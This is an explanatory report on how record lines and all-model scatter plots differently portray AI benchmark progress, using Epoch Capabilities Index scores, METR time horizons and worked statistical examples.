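# Record lines and all-model scatter plots in charts of AI benchmark progress

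## Scores, release dates and the two ways to plot them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers run a model on the whole set and report the share it gets right, so scores usually lie between 0 and 100%. Because the tasks stay the same, one chart can compare models from different years, with release date on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis. Much of the argument about how fast AI is improving depends on these charts.

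The same scores can look very different depending on how they are plotted. A record line, which tracks the best score so far, stays flat for weeks or months and then jumps. A scatter plot, which has a dot for every model, usually shows the dots rising gradually without obvious jumps. A reader who sees only the record line may conclude that AI advances by breakthroughs, while one who sees only the scatter plot may conclude that it advances smoothly.

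### What a dot stands for

On a chart of a single benchmark, each dot represents one model in one setting at one date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, lists GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model released in August 2025, at 78% on a set of mock mathematics-competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. Both scores are for the model's "medium" setting. GPT-5 mini reasons through a problem before it answers, and the user chooses how much reasoning to allow, so another setting would give another dot.

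Charts place each model at its release date, because outsiders seldom learn when a laboratory finished training a model but nearly always know when it came out. Release dates still involve some judgement. In the table that supplies most of the examples below, "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" has a release date of 25 January 2024. Testers may need weeks or months to produce a score, but the dot still goes at the release date, so the part of a chart covering last spring can change this autumn.

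### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI estimates that the best models come close to full marks on a benchmark within one to three years. After that, a much better model can score only slightly higher than a good one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to avoid this problem by estimating a single number for each model from its results on many benchmarks.

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that each model m has one ability C(m) and each benchmark b one difficulty D(b), on a common scale, and that the score depends on the gap between them:

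score(m, b) = σ( a(b) × (C(m) − D(b)) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve, and a(b) is a slope that sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. With a slope of 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of ability raises the score to 73%, a second to 88%, and a third to 95%. Equal gains in ability therefore raise the score less and less near the top, which is saturation. Scores also change little near zero, where a benchmark is too hard to tell weak models apart.

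Few models have taken every test. Ho and colleagues worked with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs (own arithmetic). The fit handles the missing scores by using overlap between tests. If some models took both an old test and a newer one, their results link the difficulties of the two tests, so a model that took only the old test can be compared with one that took only the new one.

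But the scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged, as does halving every ability and difficulty while doubling the slopes. Two values therefore have to be fixed, as on a thermometer. Ho and colleagues fixed the slope and difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning about language. For the ECI, Epoch AI instead fixes two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

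Ho and colleagues estimate an ability of 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5 at high effort. That gap of 0.84 corresponds to 20 ECI points, so OpenAI's o1, at 2.28, would score about 141 (own arithmetic). A later fit on newer data gives o1 a score of 142.67. One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the ability gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and a score of zero does not mean a model has no ability.

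Before the fit comes some cleaning. Epoch AI's description of the index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. It runs some of the tests itself, takes others from public leaderboards, and for many older tests relies on results that developers reported for their own models. It then adjusts the raw scores in two ways:

- Where a guesser would get some answers right, it moves the guesser's score to zero. A raw 70% on a test with four options per question becomes 60% (own arithmetic).
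- Where a test has a known share of faulty questions, it moves the best attainable score to 100%. The first version of FrontierMath's easier tiers had an error rate of 43%, so a raw 40% there becomes about 70% (own arithmetic).

Epoch AI excludes models with fewer than four benchmark results. For the rest, it combines results from different settings only when the model name and release date are the same, keeping the highest score on each benchmark. Each dot on an ECI chart therefore represents one model at one release date. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has three dots, at 144.63 for the March 2025 version, 143.04 for May and 145.84 for June, so a later version can score lower than an earlier one.

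Ho and colleagues concede that no single number captures a model's abilities. In their results, Claude models did better than predicted on a software-engineering benchmark and worse on one about identifying places from images. The choice of benchmarks can also determine whether a model sets a record. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the top ECI score with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167 on the software-engineering benchmarks alone.

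Epoch AI's September 2026 table also gives a 90% interval for every model's score except those of the two anchor models, which are fixed by definition. Epoch AI derived the intervals by repeating the fit on 500 bootstrap samples, which are randomly redrawn versions of the data. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126.19, with an interval from 120.78 to 130.06. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.48, with an interval from 159.33 to 165.76. The widest interval, from 33 to 72, belongs to stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, an obscure small model that scores 54.33.

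### METR's time horizon

The other series that comes up constantly in this argument is measured in time. METR, an evaluation organisation, publishes it on a page called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates as it tests new models. The page defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, not the time the model takes. METR pays professionals to attempt well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve to its success rate against task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its results varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded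 at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Charts of the time horizon normally have a logarithmic vertical axis because horizons have grown exponentially. METR compared several curves on models from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted far better than a linear one. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the rise from 5 minutes to 10 is as tall as the rise from 4 hours to 8. Steady doubling therefore appears as a straight line, whereas an ordinary axis would squeeze the early models together near the bottom and make the newest ones look like a sudden jump.

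The ECI needs no such axis because its scores already behave like the logarithm of a horizon. Ho and colleagues found that their ability estimates predicted the logarithm of METR's horizons well (an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). By their formula, the horizon doubles with roughly every 4.5 ECI points (own arithmetic). Epoch AI has since added METR's horizons to the benchmarks behind the ECI, so any agreement between the two is now partly built in.

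METR warns that its results are not a complete record of the most capable models. Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and as of its May 2026 update it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. These gaps affect the record line and the scatter plot of all models differently.

### The record line and the cloud

Number the models i = 1, 2, …, n, and let model i have release date t_i and score x_i. The pooled scatter is simply all n points (t_i, x_i). The frontier envelope, which is the formal name for the record line, is a function of the date:

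M(t) = the largest x_i among the models with t_i ≤ t

M on a given day is the highest score among all models released up to that day. M can never fall, because a new release adds a score and removes none. A model is a record, or "state of the art on release", if it scores strictly higher than every model released before it. If several models do this on the same day, only the highest-scoring one counts. For example, OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview on 12 September 2024, with ECI scores of 136.64 and 135.77. Both beat the previous best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but only o1-mini is a record.

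The rise in M at a new record is a step, the flat stretch between two records is a plateau, and the time a record stands is its tenure. A logarithmic axis changes the height of the steps but not which scores are records, because it preserves the order of the scores.

Take six invented models, A to F, released over one year:

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
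|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | A | | B | C | | | D | | E | | F | |
| Pooled scatter | 40 | | 52 | 47 | | | 50 | | 61 | | 58 | |
| Frontier envelope M(t) | 40 | 40 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 |

Plotting the middle row gives a loose scatter of points, averaging 46 for the first three models and 56 for the last three. Plotting the bottom row gives a line that rises 12 points in March, stays flat for six months, and rises 9 points in September. Models A, B and E set the records. Model F has the second-highest score of the year but doesn't raise the line, which moves only when a model beats the top score.

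If nobody had tested B, the scatter plot would lose one dot and look much the same, but the record line would change a lot. C would become a record in April at 47, D in July at 50 and E in September at 61. The five remaining models would set four records, where the six set three, and the long plateau would disappear. A missing model can therefore make a record line look smoother if it scored well above the models that followed it.

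### The table of 1 September 2026 and later editions

Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 lists the release dates, scores and intervals of about 230 models. It starts with Meta's LLaMA models of February 2023, because Epoch AI leaves out earlier models for lack of data, and ends with a model released on 13 August 2026. LLaMA-65B is the best model in the table for its first 18 days only because the data begin with the LLaMA models. Counting from GPT-4, which Epoch AI judges to be the first frontier model in the set, the record line has 18 records, from GPT-4 at 126.19 to Claude Fable 5 at 162.48 (own arithmetic).

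The table labels 23 models as state of the art, but five of them led only their own category and are not on the overall record line. Epoch AI keeps separate lists for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and for all others. GPT-4.5, for example, is labeled the best non-reasoning model of February 2025, at 137.63, although o1 had already reached 142.67.

Every new benchmark result can shift the table's estimates for all models, and in November 2026 Epoch AI changed the method as well. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents the change as a way to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give an example of such a comparison, in which GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.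 They add that scores above GPT-4's level moved by only about one point on average. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the new index depends on how perfect scores are handled. Perfect scores are a problem for any S-curve, because the curve approaches 100% without reaching it and so implies unlimited ability for a model with full marks.

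At least two models have set records since the September table. GPT-6 Astra set one, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, beat it with 174, a score that Bogaart and colleagues place above the trend for earlier reasoning models. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two on the ECI. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a separate composite, the Intelligence Index, so Anthropic's record probably still stood at the end of the month.

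Scores from different editions are not directly comparable. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in Lee's analysis and 169 in the November figures. That increase is larger than the average effect of the new method, and newer benchmark results may account for the rest. Within the November edition, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 5 points higher than Astra. Subtracting Lee's 166 for Astra from the November score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 gives a gap of 8 points (own arithmetic), 3 of which come from the change of edition.

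## How the best-score-so-far line becomes a staircase

The record line starts at the score of the first model released. Whenever a later model scores higher than the current best, the line rises to that model's score. Otherwise it stays flat, including on days with no releases.

Epoch AI applied this procedure to 149 models released by December 2025 and found 17 frontier models. The other 132 had no effect on the line. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied it to individual benchmarks using 39 models and found 7 to 10 records on each of five tests.

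### Why the line can only stay flat or jump

Each release updates the line by one rule:

new best = max(old best, new score)

When a new model is scored, the line either stays flat or rises by the full difference between the new score and the old best. Between releases it stays flat because there are no new scores. This procedure produces the staircase shape, which would look much the same if AI systems improved by a tiny, equal amount every day.

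If a laboratory's best internal model gains one point a month, and the laboratory releases its current best in months 0, 3, 4 and 9, the record line rises by 3 points, then 1, then 5. Someone who saw only the line might think that the laboratory stalled for five months and then had a breakthrough, although its pace never changed. More generally, if ability grows by a constant g points a month and the last release was d months ago, the line sits g × d points below the laboratory's best model. The next release closes that gap, so a longer wait produces both a longer plateau and a taller step.

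### What can happen during a plateau

OpenAI's o1 set a record of 142.67 on 17 December 2024. The record line then stayed flat for 104 days, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.63. Epoch AI lists 12 other models from that period. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese laboratory, reached 139.72 in January. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 141.49 eleven days later, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 141.80 in February. The next-best model was 6 points behind o1 when o1 came out, and less than a point behind by late February (own arithmetic). The record line doesn't show this narrowing because none of these models beat o1.

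The chart also leaves out the laboratories' unreleased work. Epoch AI dates the publication of OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024, three days after o1 came out, and its release to 16 April 2025. For nearly four months, the public knew of a successor that the chart could not include. The version OpenAI released may have differed from the one it announced, so the released version's score of 147.06 cannot simply be moved back to December.

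The latest plateau in the September 2026 table is similar. After Claude Fable 5 set its record on 9 June, the table lists 20 more models through 13 August. Claude Opus 5 came closest, at 161.59, 0.89 points short. A plateau means only that no model has beaten the record. The other dots show whether models were still coming out and whether the rest of the field was improving.

### The 18 records from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5

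The records below come from applying the procedure to Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, with GPT-4 as the first model. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

| Record | Release date | ECI | Step | Days since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.19 | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.51 | 0.32 | 352 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 2024) | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.61 | 1.10 | 40 |
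| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 | 1.19 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.00 | 1.20 | 38 |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | 6.64 | 84 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 6.03 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025) | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 1.96 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 2.43 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 0.45 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 | 61 |
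| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 | 47 |

The line rises 36.29 points over 1,183 days in 17 very unequal steps. The two largest, 6.64 points in September 2024 and 6.03 in December 2024, make up 35% of the rise, while the four smallest add up to only 5%. Both large steps came with OpenAI's first reasoning models, but it takes a statistical test to tell whether they mark a lasting change in the trend. The steps can be added and compared because the ECI scale is linear. According to Epoch AI's explanation of the index, a 10-point gain should in theory be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150.

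The count of 18 also depends on the rule that only the best of several same-day releases can be a record. On five of the dates in the table, OpenAI released two models that both beat the standing record. The weaker ones were o1-preview, o4-mini, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A program that read the table row by row would count five extra records if it reached the weaker model first each time. The chart would look the same, since both rises fall on one day, but the average step would shrink from 2.1 points to 1.6 (own arithmetic). Comparing only each day's highest score with the old record avoids this.

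A model that only equals the record doesn't count either. Exact ties are rare on the ECI because Epoch AI gives the scores to two decimal places. They are much more common on a test with 50 questions, where only 51 scores are possible if each question is marked right or wrong. Once a model gets full marks on such a test, the line stays flat however much later models improve.

### How step, slope and tenure fit together

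Call the steps s₁ to s_N, and let τ₁ to τ_N be the tenures of the records they ended, so that τ₁ is GPT-4's 352 days. Each step starts at the height where the last one finished, so the steps add up to the total rise, R. The tenures follow one another without gaps, so they add up to the total time, T. Dividing the rise by the number of steps gives

average step = R / N = (R / T) × (T / N) = average slope × average tenure

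For the table above, R is 36.29 points, T is 1,183 days and N is 17. The average slope is 11.2 points a year and the average tenure is 70 days, or 0.19 years. Multiplying the two gives an average step of 2.1 points. At roughly 4.5 ECI points per doubling of METR's time horizon, an average step corresponds to a horizon about 40% longer (own arithmetic).

The equation holds for every record line, but it applies only to averages. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days, and the next record was only 0.32 points higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro held it for 16 days, and the next record was 2.43 points higher. In the invented laboratory that gains a steady point a month, every step would be proportional to the wait before it. The real line mixes several laboratories, and some records came from variants such as o3-pro, which beat o3 by less than half a point after nearly two months.

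The equation implies that steps can stay the same height while progress speeds up if records are broken sooner. From o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, the line rose 14.9 points a year, a third faster than over the whole period. But records lasted only 53 days on average, so the average step was 2.2 points, almost the same as the overall 2.1. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the line rose only 3.0 points a year. Records lasted 116 days on average, and the average step was just under one point (own arithmetic).

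The average step and average tenure depend on small differences in score. If Claude 3 Opus, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro had each scored half a point less, none of them would have set a record, and no other model in the table would have set one in their place. The total rise and the slope would be the same, but the average step would increase to 2.6 points and the average tenure to 85 days (own arithmetic). Two analysts could therefore disagree about how often the frontier jumps even if they agree closely on how fast it is moving.

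The equation gives the slope of a straight line from the first record to the last. Epoch AI's figure for progress since September 2024, 14 points a year, is slightly lower than the 14.9 above because it comes from a line fitted to all 13 records of that period. Ending a period on the day of a record also makes the line look a little steeper, because it leaves out the plateau that follows. If the period from GPT-4 ends on 1 September 2026 instead of 9 June, it includes 84 more days without a record, and the average slope falls from 11.2 to 10.5 points a year (own arithmetic).

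### How the starting date changes the first step

GPT-4 has no step in the table above because it comes first. If the line started at the beginning of Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 would follow LLaMA-65B, which scored 109.71, and its step of 16.5 points would be by far the largest in the series. But LLaMA-65B comes first only because the data leaves out earlier models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had been out since March 2022.

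For its analysis up to December 2025, Epoch AI relaxed its data requirements and added models back to December 2021. In that version, GPT-3.5 scores 118.62 and GPT-4 scores 125.80, a step of 7.2 points. GPT-3.5's step is larger, at 8.7 points above a Microsoft and NVIDIA model that scores 109.97 (own arithmetic). Epoch AI warns that some of its estimates for models before 2023 are very uncertain, and the 90% interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122. Still, most of the 16.5-point step comes from starting the data in 2023, and 7 points is a much better estimate of how far GPT-4 moved the frontier.

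Dates inside the period can have a similar effect. The same extended dataset has a single Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated 24 May 2024 and scored at 132.32. The September 2026 table has two versions, one from May at 127.17 and one from September at 132.69. The extended dataset seems to pair the later version's score with the earlier date. As a result, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024 with a score of 130, is not a record in the extended dataset. The step to o1-mini is then 4.1 points, compared with 6.64 in the September 2026 table, although o1-mini's score is nearly the same in both datasets (own arithmetic).

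### How the choice of models changes the line

Splitting the models into reasoning and non-reasoning groups changes both the records and the steps. GPT-4.5 sets a record among non-reasoning models but not on the overall line. The non-reasoning line has ten records, and its tallest step is 2.7 points. The largest step on the overall line, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini, appears on neither group's line because the reasoning line begins with o1-mini. The non-reasoning line ends in February 2025 because Epoch AI treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

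According to Epoch AI, developers in the United States have produced every frontier model since 2023, so removing the Chinese models would take dozens of dots off the scatter plot without changing the record line. A record line for Chinese models alone would have its own steps, including one on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 6.6 points (own arithmetic) while the overall line was flat at o1's score. A line for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would be lower than the overall line. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model has trailed the best closed model by an average of 8 points since January 2026.

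Records also differ from one measure to another. The extended analysis includes METR's time horizons, which rose only slightly in September 2024, from 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 22 minutes for o1-preview, released the same day as o1-mini. At 4.5 ECI points per doubling, o1-preview's horizon should have more than doubled. Both horizons have wide error ranges, so this is weak evidence that the ECI step was too large. In October 2024, a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a METR record of 30 minutes, but its ECI score of 134.29 was below o1-mini's 136.64.

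A record can disappear when Epoch AI refits the index. In the edition Epoch AI used to compare how long models had led the index, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 scores 161.00, so Claude Fable 5 does not set a record. The last step in the table above then becomes part of a plateau.

### Flat steps or joined dots

After finding the records, a chart maker has to decide what to draw between them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses several versions of its data, two of which give a value for every day. The "daily max" version carries the best score forward, which produces the staircase. The "daily interpolated" version joins each record to the next with a straight line.

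The staircase and the joined line can differ by several points. On 30 October 2024, halfway between o1-mini and o1, the staircase is at 136.64 and the joined line is at about 139.7 (own arithmetic). No model in the table had scored that high by then, so the joined line is a poor guide to what people could use on a given day. Nobody could have drawn that stretch of it before o1 came out in December, because it depends on o1's score, while the staircase uses only scores already released.

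Joining the records has an advantage for measuring the rate of progress. Epoch AI argues that more frequent releases alone make progress look faster on a staircase. If a laboratory improves by one point a month and releases a model every four months, its staircase is on average 2 points below its best internal model. If it switches to monthly releases, the average gap shrinks to half a point, so the staircase gains 1.5 points that do not come from faster improvement. A joined line avoids this because every record in this example lies on the laboratory's true path. Epoch AI reports that its main conclusions held with both versions.

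Chart makers can also draw the staircase incorrectly. Plotting software can usually extend each record score either forward from its date or back to the previous record's date. If the chart maker extends scores backward, o1's 142.67 appears from September 2024, three months before its release, and every plateau has the height of the next record. Some charts stop at the latest record, which leaves out the current plateau. On the September 2026 table, a line that ends at Claude Fable 5 omits 84 days without a new record.

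Krakauer uses a third style, drawing the records as bold markers and all the other models as faded ones, then fitting a smooth curve through the bold markers. Without the steps, the general direction is easier to see, but a fitted curve can also reach impossible scores. His best-fitting curve for HumanEval, a test of writing computer code, levels off at 104%.

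## Why a scatter of all models looks smooth

Epoch AI's September 2026 table lists 230 models, and the record line from GPT-4 onwards uses 18 of them. A scatter plot also shows the other 212. Many of these scored between one record and the next, and many came out while the record line was flat. The record line forms the upper edge of the dots, but a reader has to pick it out from everything underneath.

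### How the other dots fill the gaps

The tallest step on the record line came on 12 September 2024, when o1-mini raised the record from 130.00 to 136.64. The scatter plot has no empty band between those scores, because 19 models fall there (own arithmetic). One is o1-preview, released the same day. The other 18 came out over the next nine months, from two of Google's Gemini 1.5 models later that September to Mistral's Magistral Small 1.0 the following June.

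Small and cheap models fill the space below the record line, and laboratories often release several sizes at once. On 18 September 2024, Alibaba released six sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Their scores run from 87.28 to 119.20, which makes a column of dots 32 points tall. The record line rises only 36 points from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. Next to such a column, it is easy to miss a step of six or seven points that would be obvious on a line.

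These models also keep adding dots at levels the leaders have already passed. Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 142.40, almost the same as the record of 142.67 that o1 set sixteen months earlier.

A scatter plot has no flat stretches because it shows each model only once. GPT-4 appears on 14 March 2023, whereas the record line repeats its score every day for 352 days. The table lists 54 other models from that period (own arithmetic). None of them beat GPT-4, but their scores rose over time, so the scatter plot climbs steeply while the record line stays flat. In April 2023 Falcon-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 94.33. In September Mistral 7B, which is the same size, scored 111.79, more than Meta's LLaMA-65B from February, which has nine times as many parameters.

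### What a fitted line does to the dots

Most scatter plots come with a trend line. The usual method, least squares, picks the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the dots. The line's height on a given date estimates the average score of models released then. A single remarkable model is one dot above the line. A straight line has no steps however the dots are arranged, so a smooth trend line is not evidence that individual laboratories advance smoothly.

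A line through all 230 dots, with release dates rounded to the quarter, rises about 18 points a year, while a line through the 18 records rises about 14 (own arithmetic). The full set of models can rise faster than the records because it started lower.

### Why the cloud rose faster than the record line

The table below compares the models released between April and June of each year. The 90th percentile is the score that 90% of that quarter's models fall below, and the last column shows the height of the record line at the end of June. All the figures are this report's own calculations from the September 2026 table.

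| April–June | Models | Lowest score | Mean | 90th percentile | Record line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17 | 54.3 | 97.2 | 113.7 | 126.2 |
| 2024 | 18 | 94.1 | 120.0 | 128.0 | 130.0 |
| 2025 | 21 | 130.5 | 139.9 | 146.4 | 147.5 |
| 2026 | 24 | 142.4 | 150.9 | 158.4 | 162.5 |

From 2023 to 2026, the mean rose by 53.7 points and the record line by 36.3. The difference comes from the gap between them, because

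rise in mean = rise in record line + narrowing of the gap

The average model was 29.0 points below the record in 2023 and 11.6 points below it in 2026. The record rose by 36.3 points over that period and the gap narrowed by 17.4, so the average rose by 53.7. All of the narrowing happened by mid-2025, and most of it in the first year, when the gap fell to 10.0 points. From 2024 to 2026 the average rose by 31.0 points and the record by 32.5.

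The bottom of the scatter rose most, with the lowest score up 88 points. The weakest 2026 model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 16 points higher than GPT-4, the best model of 2023. The starting point is so low partly because of one model, stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, which scored 54.33. But leaving it out raises the 2023 mean only to 99.9, and the mean would still rise 51 points by 2026.

Some of the rise comes from a change in which models are in the table. Judging by their names, eight of the 17 models from spring 2023 have 7 billion parameters or fewer. Among the 24 from spring 2026, the smallest sizes given in the names are 31 and 35 billion. This is probably because nobody had tested newer small models on enough of the benchmarks in the index, rather than because developers had stopped making them.

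Epoch AI says its top priority is to track the state of the art, so it favors leading releases from the main laboratories. It is also interested in the best open-weight models and the best models from outside the United States, but not in weak ones. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 14 tests with scores from developers, and most of them, such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande, are easy by current standards. Many of the weak models from 2023 probably got into the index through tests like these.

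Epoch AI adopted a stricter entry rule in November 2026, described in its *Methodology*. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustments for guessing and faulty questions. Previously, any four scores were enough. A small model that scores near zero on most current tests now qualifies only if it has taken four that it can partly do. A rule like this can change the slope of the cloud even if the models don't change.

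Comparing the same group of developers at both ends reduces the effect of the changing mix. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged 112.6 in spring 2023 (five models, none from Anthropic) and 154.8 in spring 2026 (nine models), a rise of 42 points. Other developers' models averaged 90.8 and 148.6, a rise of 58 points (own arithmetic). So the three leading developers account for little of the extra rise. The comparison can't show how much of the 58 points is real improvement among the other developers, because their models changed in size as well as in quality.

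Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would mean the gap between open and closed models is wider than the index shows. Many of the models in the lower part of the cloud are open-weight, so some of the narrowing may come from this tuning.

Epoch AI's work on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, shows the same pattern of catching up. The compute behind notable language models grew about 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, while growth among the largest AI models of every kind was about 5-fold a year. Language models had started small, and once the biggest of them caught up with the rest of the field, around mid-2020, their growth also slowed to about 5-fold a year. But a pool can also rise more slowly than its frontier. Across all notable models from 2010 to May 2024, compute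 grew 4.1-fold a year, compared with 5.3-fold among the largest.

Catching up also affects whether the trend lines show progress speeding up or slowing down. Up to September 2024, the line through all models on the ECI rises about 17 points a year, while Epoch AI's line through the record non-reasoning models rises 6. From October 2024, the line through all models rises about 13 points a year (own arithmetic), and Epoch AI's line through the record reasoning models rises 14. Progress therefore slowed if measured across all models, but its rate more than doubled if measured by the records. Both readings are correct, because the typical tested model improved very fast while it was catching up and then more slowly, while the best models' progress sped up.

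On a single benchmark, saturation also closes the gap, because weaker models' scores keep rising after the leaders get close to the maximum. Krakauer measures this with the standard deviation, or spread, of scores among models released around a given date. When it falls towards zero, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between models. A cloud that gets thinner towards the top of a percentage chart may therefore be due more to the test than to weaker developers catching up.

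### What the average hides

Suppose n models have an average score of A, and then one more model comes out with a score of x. The average rises by

(x − A) / (n + 1)

The table has 22 other models from the first half of 2023, with an average score of 97.6. Adding GPT-4, which scored 126.19, raises that average by 28.6 / 23, or 1.2 points, but it raises the record line by at least 7 points. At the end of June 2023, GPT-4 was still 11.5 points ahead of the best model in the table from another laboratory, Google's PaLM 2-L. A chart of averages would show almost no sign of this lead.

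A weak model can affect the mean more than a strong one. Removing stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, an obscure model, from the same half-year raises the mean by 2.0 points, which is a bigger effect than GPT-4 has. The mean can also fall while models are improving. It dropped from 107.8 for July to September 2023 to 103.6 for October to December because the later quarter includes three DeepSeek Coder models, the smallest of which scored 62.85. Without those three models, the mean would have risen to 111.5 (own arithmetic). They specialise in writing code, and Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own field.

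The arrival of reasoning models was a more important case. OpenAI released o1-mini, o1-preview and o1 between September and December 2024, and the record line rose by 12.7 points. The table lists 21 other models from 12 September to the end of that year, with a mean of 122.1. Adding OpenAI's three raises the mean by only 2 points, to 124.1 (own arithmetic). The scatter rose later, as other laboratories adopted the same approach, but at the time an analyst with only a trend line through all the models would have had little reason to suspect anything unusual.

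Ho and colleagues found a similar delay in simulations. They generated artificial scores in which progress suddenly sped up and measured how long their method took to detect the change. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did, even though the method concentrates on the leading models.

### Summaries between the cloud and the record line

The record line depends on one model at a time, and the pooled mean gives every model the same weight. Several summaries lie in between. The simplest is the mean of the k best scores so far, where k might be 5 or 10. With k = 1 it is the record line. For larger values of k, a new model counts if it beats the k-th best score, which then drops out, and the mean rises by

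(new score − k-th best score) / k

More models can move the mean of the five or ten best models than can move the record line, but each moves it by less. When o1-mini and o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, the record line rose by 6.6 points, the mean of the five best by 3.2 and the mean of the ten best by 2.0. From January to 13 August 2026, the record line rose on four days, by at most 3.2 points at a time, while the mean of the ten best rose on 16 days, by at most 1.5 points (own arithmetic).

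The mean of the ten best models also never goes down, but it rises in more and smaller steps than the record line. It measures how good the leading group is, while the record line shows only the best model. During the plateau after Claude Fable 5, the mean climbed from 157.8 to 159.5 by 13 August as rivals came closer. It usually stays close to the record line. Ho and colleagues found in late 2025 that the top ten models were within about 0.2 of their ability units of each other, roughly 5 ECI points or four months of progress at the frontier (own arithmetic).

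The mean of the ten best models also has a weakness, because one laboratory can fill several places with variants of the same model. The day before o1-mini came out, OpenAI had five of the ten places, two of them with versions of GPT-4o. Counting only each laboratory's best model would fix this, but the mean would then measure the leading laboratories rather than the leading models.

Another option is quantile regression, which fits a straight line so that a chosen share of the dots, say 90%, lies below it. It minimizes the sum of the vertical distances from the dots to the line, without squaring them, and gives different weights to dots above and below. For the 90% line, a dot above the line counts nine times as much as a dot the same distance below it, which pushes the line up until only about a tenth of the dots remain above it.

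The resulting line has no steps. It shows how good a strong release is compared with other models released around the same time. A single leader hardly moves it, because its position depends mostly on how many dots are above it, not how far above they are. In the table of quarters, the 90th percentile rises by 44.7 points between 2023 and 2026, compared with 53.7 for the mean and 36.3 for the record line.

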